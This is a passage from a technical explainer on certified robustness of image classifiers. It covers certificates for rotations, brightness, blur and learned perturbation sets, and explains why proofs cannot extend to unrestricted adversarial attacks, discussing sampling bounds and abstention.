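After a rotation, the old pixels no longer line up with the grid, so software fills each new pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Doing this twice blurs the picture more than doing it once. For example, shifting a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift of one pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0.

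For the same reason, two rotations of 15 degrees do not produce exactly the same image as one of 30, so the proof for brightness does not work for rotation. Fischer and colleagues fix this by smoothing twice. They calculate an upper limit E on the L2 distance between an image rotated in two steps and one rotated in a single step. An inner vote over pixel noise makes the classifier ignore differences up to E, and an outer vote over random angles then gives the certificate for rotation.

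The researchers later corrected their results after finding a bug in the code. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 85 per cent on MNIST and 25 per cent on CIFAR-10. It was 50 to 61 per cent on an easier, ten-class version of ImageNet and 6 to 12 per cent on the full ImageNet, depending on the error limit. The ImageNet guarantees are weaker because the researchers estimated the error from ten random angles per image, so the proof formally holds only against random attacks.

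Fischer and colleagues also point out that a classifier in use may receive an image that an attacker has already rotated, without having access to the original. This doesn't matter with an Lp budget, because the original lies within the budget of the received image. But turning a rotated image back does not restore the original, so a certificate for the received image may not cover it. They used a limit on the resulting error that should hold for nearly all images of the same kind. For 91 of 100 digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified that the classifier's answer was correct and the same as for the unseen original.

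Li and colleagues take a different approach to rotation and do not randomise the angle at all:

1. They choose N angles across the range and rotate the image to each one.
2. At each angle, they use ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to find an L2 distance R within which the answer can't change.
3. They calculate how far an image at any angle in between can be from the nearest of the N rotated images.
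4. If this distance is always below R, the certificate holds for the whole range.

The third step places a second, finer set of n angles within each gap and uses a limit on how fast the image can change with the angle. The classifier doesn't have to run on the finer set. In one CIFAR-10 calculation, N was 556 and n was 200. Without the two levels, the smoothed classifier would have had to run at about 111,000 angles for the same precision, and each run can use 10,000 noisy copies.

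### What the proofs achieved

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the worst setting. All results are percentages.

| Change | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Same classifier under attack | Undefended classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | ImageNet | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
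| Translation, up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| Rotation ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The brightness certificate is almost exact, since the attack broke nearly every image that the proof did not cover. For rotations, the method based on lines had certified 62.5 per cent of all CIFAR-10 test images at ±10 degrees and 10.6 per cent at ±30 degrees, so smoothing helped more with the wider range.

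On ImageNet, the benefit for rotation and scaling is less clear. The certified classifier did about as well as the undefended one under the rotation attack and 13 points worse under the scaling attack. A developer who mainly expects pictures of different sizes would therefore lose accuracy to get a proof that covers about a quarter of the images.

Some changes have no simple formula, such as the blur of a zooming camera. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate the change and write it as

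τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ processes the strength θ of the change, F₂ processes the image, and H turns the sum into the changed picture. They add random noise to θ and to the sum inside the network. The certified range is inversely proportional to a number M*, which is at least 1 and grows when the imitated change departs from simple addition. If M* is 2, the range is half as long as it would be with M* = 1.

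The proof strictly applies to a second network's imitation of the change, not the change itself. Hao and colleagues give a limit on the effect of the imitation's errors and conclude that it is negligible in practice. That is plausible for the blurs they trained on, but the certificate still depends on how well the second network has learned the change.

### Newer work

Slow proofs also made it difficult to train networks for better certificates, because such training runs the verifier many times. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that ran 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones and used it during training. They also certified a network for autonomous driving, which they say was a first for geometric changes.

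*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) compares popular ImageNet networks under combined rotation, translation and scaling. Its method uses an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as the image is transformed. Suppose the correct class's lead over the others can change by at most 2 points per degree of rotation. If the lead is 0.6 at one angle, the answer cannot change within 0.3 degrees on either side. Tests half a degree apart would cover the whole range if each found a lead of at least 0.6, provided the limit of 2 is correct.

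Other researchers have improved the enclosures. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each line with several connected segments, which follow the curve of a pixel's changing value more closely. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a version of the line method that runs on graphics processors and covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They report that it is faster and more precise than earlier methods.

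*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the line method, which previously handled only changes within the plane of the picture, to changes in the camera's viewpoint. A homography describes how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, changes shape when the camera moves. Certificates can therefore cover more of the changes a moving camera produces, although a homography can't describe how new sides of a solid object come into view.

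### Who checks the range?

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If researchers certified that a classifier is robust to all rotations of a picture of a 6, they would have proved that it labels the picture "6" even when people see a 9.

Smaller ranges can cause the same conflict. A 6 turned 90 degrees one way is identical to the matching 9 turned 90 degrees the other way, so no classifier can keep the right label for both over a range of ±90 degrees. A range of ±80 degrees avoids this conflict, but people might still disagree about the label of a 6 lying almost on its side.

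Li and colleagues let the attacker choose any value in a "predefined" range and support the idea that labels survive with an example: a car rotated by 10 degrees is still a car. Few people would dispute that. Some of the ranges in their experiments go much further:

- They certified 90.6 per cent of MNIST digits for blurs with a squared radius of up to 36, which means a standard deviation of 6 pixels. The whole image is only 28 pixels wide, so the strongest blur probably leaves a soft blob that many people could not read.
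- If an attacker raises both contrast and brightness by 40 per cent, a pixel value v becomes 1.4v + 0.4. On a screen, every pixel that started above about 0.43 then turns white.
- A shift of 100 pixels moves a 224-pixel photograph by almost half its width and could push an object near the edge out of the picture.

Colour ranges raise similar doubts. Mohapatra and colleagues certified the traffic-sign network for hue shifts of almost 139 degrees on average, more than enough to turn red into green. They treat the sign's meaning as unchanged but do not report testing this with drivers, who may rely on colour to tell a warning from an instruction.

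High certified accuracy can be a bad sign when the range is too wide. Suppose that 97 per cent of digits have certificates for a range, but people keep the original label over the whole range for only 90 per cent. Then, for at least 7 per cent of the digits, the classifier provably keeps the original label on some altered versions to which people no longer give that label. The certified classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested on altered digits made this kind of error.

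Researchers could choose the range the way they would choose a threshold for hue rotation, by asking people to label images at several settings. They would need to test changes in combination, because a digit may stay recognisable after a strong rotation or a strong blur but not after both. Blur, contrast, brightness and a shift in two directions make five settings, and taking the minimum and maximum of each gives 32 combinations. People would also have to label some images from the middle of the range, since a colour halfway round the wheel may be more misleading than one at the end of the range.

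The same range of rotations will not suit every image. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. On a test set with known labels, researchers could give each class its own range. When a classifier is in use, the class is not known in advance, so the developer has to choose a range that is safe for the most sensitive class or accept that some certificates will cover rotations that change the correct label.

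## Why do certificates not extend to unrestricted attacks?

Certificates do not extend to unrestricted attacks because nobody can write down the set of images the proof would have to cover. A certificate for rotations covers every angle in a range, and a computer can work out the resulting images. An unrestricted attacker may use any image that people would label correctly, and only people can decide which images qualify. Researchers have tried to learn such sets with generators, but a learned set misses some valid images and can include images whose label has changed. Testing a random sample isn't enough either, because an attacker can search for errors the sample missed.

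### The set a proof would have to cover

People may help choose the range of changes that a certificate covers, but a formula then determines which images fall within that range. Bound propagation and smoothing both rely on that formula.

For an unrestricted attack, the set is { x′ : o(x′) = o(x) }, where o is the label that people give. Suppose someone proved that the classifier f gives the same answer on this whole set, and that its answer for x is right. Then, for every x′ in the set,

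f(x′) = f(x) = o(x) = o(x′).

Certifying a classifier against unrestricted attacks on one picture of each class would prove that it agrees with people about every image they can label.

A verifier would need a formula for o to check that claim, and nobody has one. Anyone who had one could use it as the classifier. If the verifier used another neural network in place of o, it would prove only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the same images.

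This argument doesn't rule out such a proof in principle, because the number of possible images is finite and people could label them all. In practice, there are far too many to label. The argument also applies only to labels that depend on human judgment.

When a certificate covers a fixed range of images, researchers can use a labelling study to check whether those images keep their label, separately from the proof. They can't separate the label check from the proof when the attacker may use any image with the right label.

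### Learning the set from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the formula with a generator. They start with pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph and a changed version of it, and train a network called a conditional variational autoencoder. One part of the network compresses the change into a short code z. Another part, g, rebuilds the changed image from the code and the original photograph. After training, g can apply similar changes to new photographs. The learned set for a photograph x is

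S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where the length of z is measured after rescaling the codes for each photograph. The set of images may be complicated, but the set of codes is a simple ball, so researchers can apply existing methods to the codes.

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used twelve kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. They certified classifiers by randomised smoothing, adding noise to the code and taking a vote over 10,000 generated images. The table gives results as percentages at three radii, which contain the codes of about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the corrupted images.

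| Noise level | Accuracy, twelve trained corruptions | Accuracy, three new corruptions | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 3.19 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0.0 |

The 86.7 per cent equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images. If the figure is not a misprint, the proof succeeded at that radius for every image the classifier got right.

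No classifier had a certificate at radius 10.2 for any image. The researchers had set the highest noise level so that a certificate at that radius would need all 10,000 votes to agree. Another classifier, trained on attacks from the same generator, still classified 55.6 per cent of images correctly under attack at that radius. The lack of certificates may therefore have more to do with the proof method than with the classifiers.

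They also trained a generator on a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The classifier had to name the material at each pixel, such as fabric or paper. At a radius that covered half of the lighting changes, its answer was both correct and certified for 12.4 per cent of pixels.

### What a learned set misses and what it wrongly includes

A learned set leaves out every image the generator cannot produce. A generator trained to add fog and blur to photographs will not produce a new picture of a bird, so a certificate for its images does not cover that attack. Even for fog and blur, the set may contain only close approximations to the real corrupted photographs. Wong and Kolter therefore measure the distance from each real example to the nearest image they can find in the set. They also tested three corruptions left out of training. At the highest noise level, accuracy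 on these was 65.0 per cent, about 20 points lower than on the corruptions used in training.

A learned set can also include images that no longer have their original label. When Wong and Kolter searched the full set of lighting changes for images that fooled a classifier, they found some with dark shadows that obscured the objects. If a shadow completely hides a piece of fabric, nobody can tell that it is fabric, so a classifier certified to output "fabric" for that image does not match human judgment.

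Good training does not rule this out, because training reduces the average error but a certificate depends on the worst case. Wong and Kolter illustrate the difference with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². If a is 1,000, the function's average over normally distributed codes is less than 0.001. Similarly, a generator might make good images from almost every code and change the label for only a few.

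A larger ball of codes includes more of the real changes but also more images whose correct label has changed. Wong and Kolter chose a radius large enough to include every example in a separate validation set, and they consider a ball that is too large generally better than one that is too small. That makes sense for training against attacks, but it means that some certificate proofs may fail only because the classifier correctly changed its prediction.

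They assessed the generated images by measuring pixel errors and looking at samples, rather than by having people vote on the labels. A labelling study of random codes would show how often the label changes, but it could easily miss the rare codes that matter in a proof.

### A line between two faces

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certify a much smaller set. They trained several autoencoders, which turn portraits into codes and codes back into portraits, and a detector for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". To imitate a turning head, they encoded a portrait and its mirror image as e₁ and e₂, and considered every code on the line between them:

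e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

Their verifier follows this line through the decoder and then the detector. The networks bend the line into more and more pieces, so the verifier replaces groups of short pieces with boxes that contain them. If every piece and box is on the correct side of the detector's decision boundary, the attribute provably stays the same throughout the turn.

If some boxes do not lie entirely on the correct side, the verifier can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of the line that the detector gets right. For example, if one box contains 60 per cent of the line and lies entirely on the correct side, while the remaining piece crosses to the wrong side, the detector is right on at least 60 per cent of the line.

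For one portrait, the verifier proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same during the turn. In a test that gradually added a moustache to another face, 30 did. The detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the path. These tight bounds don't show whether people would still say "no beard" at each point.

Mirman and colleagues say their method can test either the detector or the generator, provided one trusts the other. If one trusts neither, it can prove only that the two are consistent. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), presents GenProve, a verifier that gives guarantees for a whole set of inputs or for a proportion of it.

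The line also covers only a tiny part of what the generator can make, because the codes have 32 or 64 dimensions and an attacker could move in any of them.

### Newer certificates over latent spaces

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, warn that moving through an ordinary generator's latent space can change an image's content arbitrarily. They reshape the space so that each direction gradually changes one feature, such as the amount of rain or whether a person's eyes are open. This should make accidental label changes less likely, but the researchers still have to choose which directions to certify and how far to move along them.

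*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a learned set to describe a street sign with different amounts of snow. A little snow leaves the sign readable, but enough snow would cover it, so someone still has to decide how much the set should include.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers on images from two generators, StyleGAN and BigGAN. One test adds noise to the generator's code. Another randomly switches visual attributes on and off, then calculates how many can be switched without changing the classifier's vote. But a bird's species label may depend on those attributes. Changing enough of them could turn one species into another, so a classifier that keeps its answer would not always be right.

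Zhang and colleagues take their reference labels from classifiers rather than people. They keep only generated images on which two kinds of classifier agree, and treat the shared answer as correct. On a set of ten everyday classes, both classifiers scored 100 per cent with noise added to the code. This means only that their votes matched the answer they had already agreed on, and both could still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also caution that results may differ for real images unlike those the generator makes.

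Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use text to define the change. Their classifier turns images and class names into vectors and chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image's. To make a picture of gyoza more "triangular", they rotate part of its vector through an angle φ, in the plane defined by two text prompts. The difference between the scores of any two classes then has the form

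A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

so they can solve for the exact point at which the answer changes.

Along a path scaled from 0 to 1, the answer for one picture stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". That may not be a mistake, because a triangular enough gyoza could look like a samosa, and the real images closest to the end of the path had the label "samosa". With "soft" as the target, the answer changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and gyoza are dumplings. The path consists of vectors rather than pictures, so researchers cannot show its points to people and ask what they see.

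Diffusion models can strengthen certificates without extending them to new kinds of change. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes methods in which a diffusion model removes the noise that randomised smoothing adds to an image. The resulting certificate still covers only small pixel changes within an L2 ball, not all the images the diffusion model could generate.

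### Testing a random sample

Instead of proving anything about every valid image, researchers could test a random selection. Suppose that people confirm the labels of 3,000 images and the classifier gets them all right. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3,000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001.

The researchers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

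This limit applies only to images from the source that was sampled. Nobody knows how to sample at random from all the images that people would call a bird, so the sample has to come from a photo collection or a generator, and an attacker can use a different source.

Even with the same source, an attacker who can privately run a classifier with a 0.1 per cent error rate on 5,000 random images has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A white-box attacker can search much more efficiently by using the classifier's gradients.

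Enlarging the sample lowers the limit only slowly. To lower it to one in a million, the classifier would have to label about three million images without an error. Collecting five human answers for each image would cost about $110,000 at CIFAR-10H's rate of pay, and an attacker could still run millions of private tests.

Mirman and colleagues can calculate, without the statistical uncertainty of sampling, the proportion of a line on which a detector is right. But for the "no beard" attribute, the detector is wrong on 16.5 per cent of the line, and an attacker could choose from that part.

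Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it gives a guarantee against an attacker who searches, because researchers can calculate the largest effect an allowed change could have on the vote. They have no such calculation for an attacker who submits a completely new photograph.

### Partial certificates and abstention

Defenders can reply that a certificate is useful even if it doesn't cover every attack. A proof for rotations forces an attacker to find another method, at least for the images it covers. A certificate for a learned set can also rule out errors from several common problems, even at a small radius. In Wong and Kolter's set, a radius of 5 includes all of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog.

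An attacker can choose both the image and the method of attack. Li and colleagues certified only about three in ten ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees, so an attacker could look for errors among the rest. They also report that their classifiers resist some image corruptions for which they have no certificates, but they base this on tests rather than proofs. Separate certificates for rotation and blur do not cover an image that is both rotated and blurred. They also do not cover newly made images, such as the digits that Song and colleagues used against certified classifiers.

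Abstention offers a different kind of protection. A classifier that may answer "I don't know" has to satisfy only

f(x) = o(x) or f(x) = "I don't know"

for every valid image x. A classifier that always abstains satisfies this perfectly and is useless, which is why Brown and colleagues limited abstention on clean photographs in their contest.

A more useful classifier could answer only when an image is within a small distance of a labelled example. If people would give every image within that distance the same label as the example, the classifier would never give a wrong class, and nobody would have to label any other images. But almost every new photograph would be too far from the examples, so the classifier would abstain.

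A classifier that answers only on familiar images would need a broader test of familiarity, such as a second neural network, to answer more often. An attacker could then look for an image that passes this test and still fools the classifier. To prove that no such image exists, researchers would need to know the human label of every image that passes.

Abstaining can also give an attacker what they want. A car that does not recognise an altered stop sign still has to stop or keep going. A website that cannot classify a video has to block it, show it or send it to a person for review. If it shows the video by default, someone streaming a pirated boxing match only has to alter the picture enough that the classifier abstains.
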